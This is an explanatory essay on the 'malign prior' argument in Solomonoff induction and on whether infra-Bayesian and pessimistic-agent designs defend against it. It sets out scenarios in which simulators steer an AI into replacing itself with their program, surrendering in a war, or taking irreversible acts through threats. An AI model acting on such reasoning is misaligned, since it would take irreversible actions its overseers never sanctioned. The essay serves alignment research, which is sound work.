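# Infra-Bayesian and physicalist defences against malign hypotheses in idealized induction

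## What is a malign hypothesis, and how could it take over an ideal predictor?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an idealized method of prediction. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. No real computer can carry it out, because it would have to run infinitely many programs for unlimited time, but theorists use it as a model of perfect learning from evidence. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the method has a weakness because some short programs describe whole universes, and some of those universes would contain intelligent beings with a motive to shape the predictions of anyone who relies on the method.

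This weakness is one reason Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel want to redefine the ideal agent. They work in the learning-theoretic alignment agenda, a research programme aimed at defining mathematically what a learning agent does and proving when it is safe. They propose infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision in which the agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judges a plan by its worst case over the set. They also propose infra-Bayesian physicalism, which adds world models that don't refer to the agent's own sensors.

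The worst-case part starts from Knightian uncertainty, where a reasoner assigns no single probability. Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan in a podcast interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), that the agent's belief is a credal set, which is a convex set of probability distributions ("convex" means that any weighted average of two members is also a member). The agent then follows the maximin rule, picking the policy whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest, as if an adversary chose the distribution. Suppose the credal set for a coin holds every chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.7. At even odds, a one-dollar bet on heads has a worst-case expectation of −$0.20 and a bet on tails has one of −$0.40. Declining both has an expectation of zero, so the agent declines. An ordinary Bayesian assigns heads a single probability in that range and, unless it is exactly 0.5,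 takes one of the bets.

### The prior and the agent built on it

To define the Solomonoff prior, fix a universal Turing machine, which is a machine that can run any program. A program p of length ℓ(p) bits gets a weight of about 2^−ℓ(p), and the prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that reproduce it:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

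After seeing 0101, the predictor compares M(01010) with M(01011) and scales them to sum to one. If two programs have both reproduced all the data so far and one is k bits shorter, the shorter one stays 2^k times as probable until their outputs differ. A program's running time does not affect its probability.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, combines a prior of this kind with a planner. It considers every computable environment, weights each by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Like the prior, AIXI is uncomputable, and theorists use it as a reference point for real designs.

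AIXI is a Cartesian agent, meaning that a fixed boundary separates it from the world and its hypotheses describe only its own stream of actions and observations. The laws of physics alone cannot serve as one of these hypotheses, because they describe quantum fields or particles, while the agent has to predict the pixels of its camera. A complete hypothesis also needs a bridge rule, which translates physical states into the agent's observations and its actions into physical changes. Kosoy stressed to Filan that the physics may be short and elegant, but the bridge rule is extremely complex because it has to pick out one device in the universe. The agent's starting assumptions also don't make it any more likely to find itself in a robot than in a clump of dust in outer space.

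One of her examples of the trouble this causes involves no simulators. Someone throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel goes black. No physicist would expect the fine-structure constant to change as a result. But "all pixels black" has a very short description from the camera's side of the boundary, so the hypothesis "ordinary physics until all pixels go black, different physics afterwards" is only a few bits longer than ordinary physics. The Cartesian agent therefore has to give it significant weight.

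### Christiano's argument

Christiano's argument relies on the same arbitrariness on a larger scale. Mark Xu (2020) explains the argument in full in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

Some programs in the prior simulate universes, and these programs can be very short. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, takes 96 bytes in one programming language and as few as 6 in another. Xu guesses that a universe able to produce agents with goals, its starting state, and a rule for reading output from it would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes in total. He estimates that anyone using the prior for an important decision would first feed it at least a megabyte of evidence. Any program that still fits that much data would be long anyway, and the simulators' universe would account for only a tiny part of its length.

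A program that simulates a universe must also specify an output channel: which part of the universe to read, and when. Xu's example is a program that simulates our own universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 each hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Anyone who controls whether the iron is there can control what the program predicts. The inhabitants of a simple universe could work out their own laws, realize that programs describing their world carry weight in the prior, look for the places in their world with the shortest descriptions, and write their chosen predictions there.

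The simulators can ignore universes where nobody uses the prior for anything important, and favour predictors whose universal machine gives the simulators' own world a short description. Xu estimates the share of universes with a suitable machine at between one in a million and one in a billion, and the share of important decisions at one in a thousand. These figures are guesses, as Xu acknowledges. If they are right, concentrating on the chosen targets multiplies the simulators' weight there by 10^9 to 10^12, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

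The simulators then supply correct predictions for as long as they need to keep their weight, and deviate when doing so serves their goals. Xu argues that this switch adds no bits to the program, because the program only specifies a universe, and the inhabitants decide by their own reasoning to be accurate now and deceptive later. Xu offers this as an answer to the objection that a program which predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one which just predicts correctly, and so should get less weight. A hypothesis is malign, as opposed to merely wrong, when it predicts well until a chosen moment because agents inside it pick its predictions to influence whoever uses the prior.

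Kosoy and Appel describe the scenario for an agent that acts, and they emphasise the bridge rule. Kappa is a superintelligent Cartesian AI in our world. Mu is a superintelligent agent in another universe, which can be purely hypothetical as long as Kappa's prior covers it. Mu runs simulations of Kappa's surroundings and arranges them so that a simple bridge rule is enough to read off Kappa's observations. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy imagined simulators who write the observations into their equivalent of electron spins, which have a short description in basic physics.

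Kappa now has two accounts of its experience. On the ordinary account, the fact that Kappa sees through this particular camera has no explanation and takes many bits to specify. On the simulation account, Kappa sees through it because Mu wanted to influence Kappa. Kappa therefore becomes overwhelmingly confident that it is inside Mu's simulation, and has to estimate what Mu wants. It does this using what Kosoy calls metacosmology, a theory of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to value. Kosoy calls the manoeuvre an acausal attack because no signal ever passes from Mu to Kappa.

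In a review posted beneath Xu's exposition, Kosoy lists what the attack requires: a bias towards simple explanations, Cartesian hypotheses, and enough reasoning power to do metacosmology. She deliberately leaves out unlimited computation. Xu had suggested that the problem might not matter in practice because the prior is so hard to compute, and that a "speed prior", which also penalizes running time, might reduce the simulators' share. Kosoy thinks the threat extends to any sufficiently powerful Cartesian AI. She describes this picture as informal and leaves the formal analysis for later, so the extension beyond Solomonoff induction rests on intuition so far.

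### Why the refutation comes too late

The simulators need only one false prediction to take over, and they choose when to make it. The next observation then refutes their hypothesis, which Kosoy acknowledges in the interview with Filan and calls the only limit the simulators face. In the simulation, an AI that replaces itself with a program the simulators designed gets something wonderful, and an AI that refuses gets something horrible. Kappa makes the replacement. The reward never arrives and the malign hypothesis's probability drops to zero, but by then a different AI is running, with the simulators' goals.

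Restricting the AI to making forecasts doesn't help much, because people act on what it predicts. A pure predictor never replaces itself, but the simulators can still choose a forecast that leads people to do something they cannot undo.

In the same conversation, Filan raised a variant for agents that act, in which the malign hypothesis is never refuted. Under this hypothesis, everything goes on as normal while the AI follows a certain policy, but the first departure from that policy brings catastrophe. An AI that believes this never departs, so it observes only what ordinary physics would also have predicted, and the odds between the two hypotheses don't change. The hypothesis is false only about what would have happened if the AI had departed, and Kosoy agreed that no observation can falsify that.

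### A ledger in bits

The figures in this illustration are invented. Nobody knows the real ones or could compute them exactly, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every possible output.

| | True hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 400 bits | 350 bits (the simulators' simpler universe) |
| Getting from physics to observations | 150 bits (bridge rule) | 100 bits (readout and choice of target) |
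| Total | 550 bits | 450 bits |

The malign hypothesis is 100 bits shorter, so the odds in its favour are 2^100 (about 10^30) to 1. Kosoy used the same gap in the interview. Kappa would give its real situation a probability of roughly 8 × 10^−31, and no amount of data on which the two hypotheses agree would change that.

Solomonoff induction's error guarantee limits how much error the predictor makes but not when, so it doesn't rule out a takeover by a malign hypothesis. Compared with any given program, the predictor's total error over all time is larger by at most about that program's length in bits. In the discussion under Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), one commenter used a version of this bound to defend the prior. Another replied that a hypothesis with goals of its own can stay well within the bound and choose when to make its mistakes.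 A simple calculation supports the second commenter. Measure the error on each observation as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave it, and suppose that only two hypotheses survive the early data, a malign one about 450 bits long and a correct one about 550 bits long. The predictor accumulates about 450 bits of error while learning to predict well, which is the length of the malign hypothesis it ends up using. When that hypothesis deviates, the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of 2^−100, which adds another 100 bits. The total is about 550 bits, which the guarantee allows.

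The least certain entry in the table is the 100 bits for readout and choice of target. The malign program contains the simulators' laws but not ours, so our laws must come from the simulators' choice of whom to simulate. If they care about only a handful of worlds, 100 bits may be enough. If they simulate every world with laws of up to 400 bits, picking out the simulation that matches ours takes about as many bits as writing down our laws, and the malign program loses its advantage.

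Wyeth settles on the second way of counting. He calls the simulators' world Adversaria and the predictor's world Predictoria. He reasons that both hypotheses have to specify Predictoria's laws, so the only difference is whether Adversaria's laws take more bits than a pointer to our particular predictor. Counted this way, the honest hypothesis is shorter in the invented example (150 bits against 350). He also argues that the honest pointer can't be much longer than Adversaria's laws. Those laws readily produce intelligence, so an honest hypothesis could include them as a definition of "intelligence" and use that definition to find us. If he is right, it is hard for the malign hypothesis to gain a 100-bit lead.

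In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai strengthens the simulators' position by giving both worlds the same laws. The programs then differ only in their starting conditions and pointers, so their lengths are nearly equal, and Adversaria can run a trillion copies of Predictoria, whose combined weight far exceeds the original's. A reply further down denies that a trillion copies bring a trillionfold gain. This is presumably because singling out one copy among a trillion adds an index of about 40 bits to the pointer, which cancels the gain from summing over the copies.

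### Would the simulators bother?

Besides the count of bits, the argument needs somebody in the simple universe to want to do all this. Xu gives several reasons why they might not. The prior ignores running time, but the simulators have to supply the computation, which they could use for things they enjoy instead. Civilizations with different aims might push the predictions in opposite directions and cancel out. And creatures who evolve long after their universe begins cannot affect the places that are simplest to read, such as a cell in the first moments of the Game of Life.

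Xu answers each objection. Some universes will have spare computing power. A hypothesis's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one simple civilization may dominate any given version of the prior. If there are instead a hundred equal rivals, they could each act with a one per cent chance and share the gains. Christiano pointed out that an honest hypothesis has the same difficulty with the readout, since a particular person's typing from a particular date is also hard to specify. Xu describes the argument as closer to an existence claim than a universal one, since it needs only one simple universe with suitably motivated inhabitants. That makes it hard to refute, but nobody has exhibited such a universe.

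Wyeth lists more requirements and is less impressed. Adversaria must be simple and yet evolve intelligent life fairly quickly because, as Abram Demski noticed, specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematical universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria. He adds that the hypothesis loses weight with time. The simulators would intervene at moments that are easy to describe, such moments become rarer, and each one that passes without an intervention is evidence against the hypothesis. Dai also addressed this, arguing that the simulators can stop a run after intervening and start a new one from an untouched state, which keeps their combined weight up. Wyeth concedes that the decline would be slow anyway, with fear of Adversaria affecting Predictoria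 for many years.

### Attack or correct inference?

Even if the bit count favours the simulators, it isn't obvious that Kappa has made a mistake. Wyeth used to think it hadn't, because he thought the Solomonoff prior handles evidence properly. On that view, if the prior gives high probability to a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should expect interference too, and we shouldn't call it an attack.

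Wyeth changed his mind in 2025 after talking to several researchers at a conference, and he credits Sam Eisenstat with the explanation that convinced him. The Solomonoff prior doesn't assume that the inductor is running on a computer. We know that anything which makes inferences about our universe is also part of it, so we would never seriously consider that our observations might come from the inside of a star. The prior doesn't include this knowledge. Under the prior, it is an enormous coincidence that the inductor's data come from a robot's camera, and the malign hypothesis explains the coincidence by the simulators' interest in decision makers. Wyeth calls the inductor's surprise "apparently inappropriate". If he is right, the malign hypothesis gains probability by explaining something that needed no explanation. He compares this to a dualist who finds it so unlikely that he is a thinking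 being rather than a rock that he infers a thinking creator who takes a personal interest in him.

This seems the best available answer, because it identifies specific knowledge that we have and the prior lacks. It leaves open how many bits that knowledge is worth, and Wyeth still guesses overall that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

Some commenters disputed even that much. The one who relied on the error bound expects the argument to fail once someone tries to formalize it. Another objected that simulation hypotheses are compatible with anything, so being in a simulation is no evidence of what the simulators want. Wyeth replied that the values of such civilizations may have regularities that push in a common direction. A third commenter blamed decision theory, arguing that if Kappa's policy is never to do what simulators want, they gain nothing by simulating it, and Kappa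 can treat the scheme as improbable. The response was that Kappa needs a model of its situation before it can reason this way, that the model comes from the prior, and that from the inside a malign hypothesis is just a belief about how the world is. The two did not settle the disagreement, partly because the kind of counterfactual the proposal relies on has no agreed formal definition.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a case that Kappa is in error in *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026). He puts simulation scenarios in the same class as the scenario in which the world has been exactly as we remember it but turns into plum jam tomorrow. Our evidence doesn't rule that out, but a rational person gives it negligible credence before looking at any evidence. Schwarz thinks they should do the same with an unseen outer layer of reality.

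Schwarz also attacks the principle behind most simulation arguments, which is that if many beings have experiences like mine, I am equally likely to be any of them. His test case is the Boltzmann brain, a mind assembled by random fluctuations of matter. Suppose our physics implies that Boltzmann brains with exactly our experiences are very common. The principle then implies that we are probably Boltzmann brains. But our physics also includes the fact that we live on a planet, which is false of Boltzmann brains. We can therefore keep the principle only by giving almost no credence to the physics, which was our only reason to believe in the brains, so Schwarz keeps the physics and rejects the principle.

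Schwarz is writing about what people should believe, not about Solomonoff induction, but his view bears on Kappa. He thinks we shouldn't posit extra layers of reality without necessity, whereas the Solomonoff prior gives shorter programs more weight, and an extra layer can make a program shorter. If he is right about rational credence, the prior formalizes it poorly and the 2^100 is an artefact. He also asks what entitles anyone to prior opinions about simulators' aims, and metacosmology consists of such opinions. He concedes that his reasoning begs the question against someone who already believes in the simulation. An AI designer who wanted a prior that discounts sceptical scenarios would also need a definition of "sceptical" that a program could apply, and Schwarz doesn't supply one.

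David Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), thinks the focus on program lengths is a distraction. In his version, humanity asks a truthful, superintelligent Oracle which decision the President will approve of ten years later, going to war with some aliens or accepting their unjust demands. War is the better choice by any ordinary calculation. But the Oracle reasons that simulations of an oracle at a pivotal moment are easy to run, that it is therefore probably in one, and that the simulation's most likely purpose is to influence oracles like itself. It estimates that values like the aliens' are more common than human values among civilizations that might run such simulations. It therefore recommends surrender, because it expects the simulators to show it a satisfied President if it does.

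In the Solomonoff version, a single simulation in an easily described part of a simple universe has the same effect that a great many simulations have here. Matolcsi uses the prior only to weight observers, because counting them makes no sense in an infinite universe. Kosoy's list of ingredients already suggested this view, though her argument centres on a bridge rule, which his doesn't need.

Matolcsi offers two diagnoses. One is that the Oracle and the humans disagree about whether they are in a simulation. A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens protests that nobody would simulate him in detail just to fool an Oracle, and the Oracle answers that he doesn't exist. Kosoy likewise holds that the conclusion depends on the observer's position. Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for probabilities when what matters is expected value. Even an Oracle that considers the humans as real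 as itself could conclude that everyone is in a simulation together, because the resources needed to simulate one planet are small next to the future of a universe. He suggests weighting each possibility by how much depends on the decision, which means acting more or less as if the world were unsimulated, since far more depends on the decision in that case.

How well that remedy works depends on the odds. If they were a million to one in favour of a simulation, the real world would need only a million times as much at stake to balance them, but at the ledger's odds it would need about 10^30 times as much. The simulators can also raise the stakes on their side. Matolcsi acknowledges in a footnote that they might reward the beings they simulate with resources in the outer universe, which may be very large.

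## Do worst-case beliefs stop a malign hypothesis on their own?

Matolcsi's remedy depends on the odds, and so does the worst-case rule in infra-Bayesianism. The agent takes the worst case inside each hypothesis, then weights the hypotheses by their prior probability, as a Bayesian would. A malign hypothesis with enough weight therefore still determines what the agent does. A designer could instead have the agent prepare for the worst case across all the hypotheses together, however improbable it is. That would sometimes stop the simulators, but not if they threatened every alternative to the act they want.

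### Worlds that no hypothesis describes

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to solve a different problem, the non-realizable setting, in which none of the learner's hypotheses describes the true environment exactly. Almost all the theory of learning agents assumes the realizable setting, in which one of the hypotheses does. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that an agent in the real world is never in the realizable setting. The agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must be easier to compute than the agent is. The world contains the agent, so it can't be easier to compute than the agent. Other agents add to the difficulty, because if agent A's hypotheses include a full model of agent B, then B's usually can't include a full model of A. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a newer introduction to the theory, also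 covers agents that could represent the true environment but don't consider it possible at the start.

Solomonoff induction has this problem even with unlimited computing power. Kosoy has described how to construct, for any predictor, a sequence that it predicts badly. Each bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so it accumulates at least one bit of error at every step. When the predictor is Solomonoff induction, its error guarantee implies that no program in its prior predicts the sequence well either.

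A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all easy to compute is certain that the world is easy to compute. Kosoy calls this belief dogmatic. It is also false, and she isn't surprised that an agent gets into trouble when it is certain of something false.

### Even bits and odd bits

Appel (who posts as Diffractor) and Kosoy set out their alternative in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). Their agent tries to learn some properties of the world rather than describe all of it. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe. The agent can still hold the hypothesis that the even bits are 0, which it represents by the credal set of all probability distributions in which this is certain. The set includes a distribution in which the odd bits are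 fair coin flips, one in which they are all 1, and some that are uncomputable. The agent never has to list the members, because it only uses the property they share.

If someone pays the agent a dollar for each even-numbered bit it predicts correctly, always guessing 0 earns the full amount under every distribution in the set, so the worst-case value is also the full amount. More generally, if the true distribution is in the set, the agent's actual expected utility is at least the worst-case value it computed, because that value is the minimum over the set.

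In the 2022 interview, Filan asked what the agent would lose by averaging over the set instead. Kosoy replied that it isn't clear what such an average means in an infinite-dimensional space, but that the main problem is losing the guarantee. An average is a single distribution, so using it brings back ordinary Bayesianism. The coin from the previous section could have any chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.7. An even average gives 0.55, so a one-dollar, even-money bet on heads has an expected gain of ten cents. If the real chance is 0.4, the bet loses twenty cents on average. The worst-case agent cannot lose because it declines the bet.

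Averaging can also damage beliefs about the part of the world that the agent could have learned. Kosoy pointed out that a Bayesian with no correct hypothesis about the odd bits may fail to learn the even bits, even if one of its hypotheses is right about them. An invented example shows how:

- Hypothesis A makes every even bit 0, which is correct, and gives each odd bit a 0.1 chance of being 1.
- Hypothesis B treats the even bits as fair coins, which is wrong, and gives each odd bit a 0.9 chance of being 1.

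In reality, 80 per cent of the odd bits are 1s, in an order that neither hypothesis can predict. After a hundred bits of each kind, the even bits favour A by a factor of 2^100, but the odd bits favour B by a factor of 9^60, or about 2^190. A Bayesian that started with equal credence in each hypothesis now favours B by about 2^90 to 1, so it believes that the even bits are fair coins even though all hundred it has seen were zeros.

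An infra-Bayesian can replace A and B with credal sets that constrain the even bits in the same way but leave the odd bits unconstrained. Every member of B's set gives the hundred even zeros a probability of at most 2^−100, whatever it predicts for the odd bits. A Bayesian could also repair this example by pairing every rule for the even bits with every rule for the odd ones, but it would have to know in advance which parts of the world it can treat separately.

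Readers of the original posts questioned the choice of the worst case. One objected that people don't plan their day around the possibility of having a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy answered that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and plan accordingly. She says the agent assumes the worst only about things it cannot know. She defends the rule because it guarantees a minimum expected utility, while planning for the best case gives no comparable guarantee. That minimum may be well below what a less cautious agent would achieve, and the shortfall must count towards the agent's regret.

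### Keeping a plan after new evidence

An agent that plans for the worst case can make a good plan and then abandon it after seeing new evidence. Appel and Kosoy illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. The agent could be in either of two environments and assigns no probabilities to them. In COPY, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the agent says, but after heads it is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

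Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. The plan is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up would be worth 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. (Appel and Kosoy consider only plans that don't randomize.)

Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent updates each distribution by Bayes' rule and considers only what can still happen. Saying "heads" gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst-case reward is 0 for both answers, so the agent no longer has a reason to keep to its plan.

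The agent has lost track of what it stood to gain if the coin had landed tails. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace each probability distribution with an a-measure, which is a distribution multiplied by a scale factor, together with a constant. The scale factor records how probable the distribution made the evidence so far. The constant records the expected utility from the branches that didn't happen, given what the agent would have done in them. The value of a plan under an a-measure is

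scale × (expected utility from here on) + constant,

and the agent picks the plan whose lowest value over the set is highest. In the example, both scale factors are 0.5. The constants are 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, assuming that the agent would have said "tails" after tails.

| Answer after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
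| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it had planned. Kosoy acknowledged in the 2022 interview that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in a different mathematical form. She and Appel contributed the a-measures and the connection to the theory of learning agents. Oddly, under this rule the agent's beliefs after an observation depend on its utility function and on what it would have done had it observed something else.

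Kosoy prefers an equivalent description, in which a belief is a rule that assigns a value to every bet. Under an ordinary probability distribution, half of one bet plus half of another is worth the average of the two, but under an infra-Bayesian belief it can be worth more. With the coin of uncertain bias, a dollar bet on heads is worth less than zero, and so is a dollar bet on tails, but betting fifty cents on each is worth exactly zero because the two bets cancel.

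The update rule doesn't weaken a malign hypothesis relative to the true one while both predict the same observations, because their scale factors shrink together. When the malign hypothesis makes a false prediction, its scale factor falls to zero, leaving only a constant that is the same for every later choice. But by then the agent has already acted. An agent that reliably keeps its plans will also keep a plan to do what the simulators want.

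### A simplicity prior over credal sets

An infra-Bayesian agent normally has many hypotheses, each of them a credal set, and a prior over them. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, the agent scores a policy by finding the worst case within each hypothesis and then averaging the results according to the prior:

V(π) = Σ w_i × (lowest expected utility of π over the credal set C_i),

where w_i is the prior weight of hypothesis i.

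The same score comes from a single, larger credal set. This set contains every average that takes one distribution from each hypothesis i and gives it weight w_i. The minimum over this set is V(π), because the lowest average comes from taking the lowest member of each hypothesis. The weights are fixed, so an imaginary adversary choosing from this set can pick the worst distribution in each hypothesis, but it can't put all the probability on the worst hypothesis.

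To favour simple hypotheses as the Solomonoff prior does, a designer must measure the length of a credal set, and can do so with oracle machines. An oracle machine is a program that can send questions to an outside source, the oracle, and use the answers. If the designer leaves the oracle completely unspecified, a single program gives a different probability distribution for each way the oracle might answer. Those distributions and all their averages form a credal set, and a program of ℓ bits gives its set a weight of about 2^−ℓ. The hypothesis "the even bits are 0" then needs only a very short program, which prints 0 at the even positions and copies the oracle's answer at the odd ones.

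An infra-Bayesian simplicity prior assumes less about the world than an ordinary one. Kosoy argues that an agent with limited computing power must falsely assume that the universe is simple and easy to compute if it uses an ordinary simplicity prior. With the infra-Bayesian version, it assumes only that the universe has some simple, easily computed properties that it can exploit.

But the new prior also contains every hypothesis in the old one. A program that never consults the oracle gives a credal set with a single member, so the worst case is just the expected utility under that member. The simulators' program can be one of these, at about the same length as before. The true hypothesis might become shorter, since it can leave parts of the world unspecified, but it still has to predict whatever the agent's choices depend on. For a Cartesian agent, that requires a bridge rule. The construction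 doesn't close the 100-bit gap from the previous section.

### Weighted mixtures and threats

Suppose an agent can take an ordinary act, a safe act that achieves little, or the irreversible act that the attackers want. This example uses invented payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Act | True world | Malign world | Weighted mixture (odds of 2^100 to 1 for the malign world) | Single worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
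| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0 | about 6 × 10^−31 | 0 |
| Safe | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Attackers' | 0.01 | 1 | almost 1 | 0.01 |

Under the weighted mixture, which is Kosoy and Appel's rule, the agent takes the attackers' act. Each hypothesis here has only one member, so the mixture gives the same scores as ordinary expected utility. The agent would choose the ordinary act if it gave the malign world a probability below about 44 per cent and the attackers' act above that level, so it would never choose the safe act.

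Taking the worst case inside each hypothesis neutralizes vague threats. If a hypothesis specifies only that powerful simulators exist and might do anything, its worst case is equally bad for every act, so it adds the same amount to every act's score and cannot affect the choice. Appel made this point about an agent that plays a gambling game and assigns 5 per cent probability to "anything could happen, including a meteor strike". Every act scores as death under that hypothesis, so the agent plays as though the normal game were certain. Simulators have to favour a particular act to influence the agent.

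Appel also considered hypotheses that do favour a particular course, of the form "follow this exact sequence of actions or something terrible happens". If the agent's prior consists of many such hypotheses, each with a different sequence and an equally bad penalty, the agent follows the sequence from the hypothesis with the most weight. Appel compared this to AIXI's behaviour. Filan's unrefuted threat, in which disaster follows the first departure from a certain policy, has the same form, so an agent using the weighted mixture is no better protected against it than AIXI.

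### A single worst case over all the hypotheses

A designer can make the agent ignore the odds by having it rate each plan by its minimum value across all the hypotheses that the evidence hasn't refuted. An imaginary adversary can then put all the probability on whichever hypothesis is worst for the plan. In the table, this agent chooses the safe act whether the odds for the malign world are 2^100 to 1 or 1 to a million.

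The simulators can no longer get the agent to take the act they want, but they still prevent it from taking the ordinary act, which would have yielded 0.8 in the true world.

The attackers can steer the agent again by threatening the safe act too. Suppose the malign world gives a reward of 0 for it. The ordinary and safe acts then both have a worst case of 0, while the attackers' act has a worst case of 0.01, so the agent takes the attackers' act. The attackers need not promise a reward of 1, because any reward above 0 has the same effect. But their act must lead to something slightly better than the worst possible outcome in the true world. Otherwise all three acts would tie at 0, and the threat would give the agent no reason to prefer the attackers' act.

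Even in the original table, the safe act wins only if the agent cannot usefully randomize. With a private source of randomness, the agent could take the ordinary act 55 per cent of the time and the attackers' act 45 per cent of the time. This mixture is worth about 0.45 in both worlds, more than the safe act's 0.3, but it gives the simulators their irreversible act almost half the time. Appel and Kosoy treat a random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or insecure. If the malign hypotheses include simulators who control the generator, those simulators can make it select the ordinary act and then give the agent 0. Randomizing would then have a worst case of 0, so the agent would go back to the safe act.

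A more serious difficulty is that a prior over all computable worlds contains so many hypotheses that, for any act, there is an unrefuted one in which that act leads straight to disaster. Every act then has a worst case of 0, and the agent has no basis for choosing one over another. To avoid this, the designer has to exclude the least probable hypotheses, which makes the prior weights matter again.

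### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that makes this kind of exclusion. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models in this set. A model's probability affects whether it enters the set but has no effect after that.

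If the odds favour the malign hypothesis over the true one by 2^100 to 1, a threshold of β = 0.95 gives no protection. The top set contains only the malign hypothesis, so the agent takes the act the attackers want. The set includes the true hypothesis only if β is within about 2^−100 of 1.

The agent can also defer to a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe, by letting it choose the next action. The agent first draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0, a rule Cohen and Hutter call the "zero condition".

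Deferral would not help if the top set contained only the true world and the malign world that threatens both alternatives. The attackers' act has a worst case of 0.01, so the zero condition doesn't apply. The agent would almost certainly draw the malign world-model, where a mentor who takes the ordinary act earns 0, so it would see no advantage in asking.

The agent's protection comes from other models in the top set. For any event E that has never happened and that a program within certain time and memory limits could recognize, the agent's class contains a model μ_E that matches the true world-model μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, observations can't distinguish the two models, so the weight of μ_E stays at a fixed fraction c_E of the weight of μ. If β is high enough to bring μ_E into the top set, any act that would cause E has a worst-case value of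 0. The agent then does something else or, if every act has a worst-case value of 0, asks the mentor.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world. The designers don't have to define E or even think of it in advance.

This theorem applies to the attackers' act if the agent has never done anything like it before. The malign hypothesis gives 0 to the ordinary and safe acts and μ_E gives 0 to the attackers' act, so the agent defers to the mentor. The attackers' threat against every alternative no longer works, because the top set also contains a threat against obeying them. The mentor's choice can then test that threat. World-models in this theory don't depend on who chose an action, so if the mentor takes the ordinary act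 and a reward follows, this refutes the hypothesis that the act yields no reward.

The protection requires a threshold β extremely close to 1. Suppose that w(μ) is 2^−100, as it would be at the ledger's odds, and that c_E is 2^−20. To keep the probability of failure below 1 per cent, β must be within about 8 × 10^−39 of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest first letting the mentor act for a long time, then using the resulting beliefs as the new prior. This would normally give the true world much more weight. But a malign hypothesis predicts accurately until the moment of attack, so this training would not reduce the 2^100 odds against the true world.

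Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. These results concern the long run and compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation. They could still hold for an agent that had already done something irreversible, if the mentor could do no better from that point. The protection against a takeover therefore comes from the theorem about unprecedented events.

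All these results assume realizability, meaning that the true world is one of the agent's world-models. In an exchange with Cohen, Kosoy said that Cohen and Hutter use pessimism to avoid traps in a world that the agent can represent, whereas infra-Bayesianism uses it for worlds that the agent can't represent. Cohen agreed that the two lines of work prove very different things, but noted that the agents pick their actions in a similar way. Kosoy thought there might be a way to merge the two approaches. That would be useful here because infra-Bayesianism, as described so far, has no counterpart to the mentor.

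### Refining hypotheses, and the turn to physicalism

Kosoy has suggested another way to use credal sets, in a discussion about whether an algorithm can keep track of every plausible hypothesis. The other participant doubted that it could, partly because a malign hypothesis could reason about a short list of possibilities while the algorithm had to search for all of them. Kosoy answered that the algorithm doesn't have to find every plausible hypothesis, as long as it doesn't miss the true one. She offered several ideas for the search. In one of them, progressive refinement, the algorithm would start with coarse infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which leave much about the world unspecified, and divide them into more specific ones. The plausible hypotheses at any moment would be the leaves of a tree.

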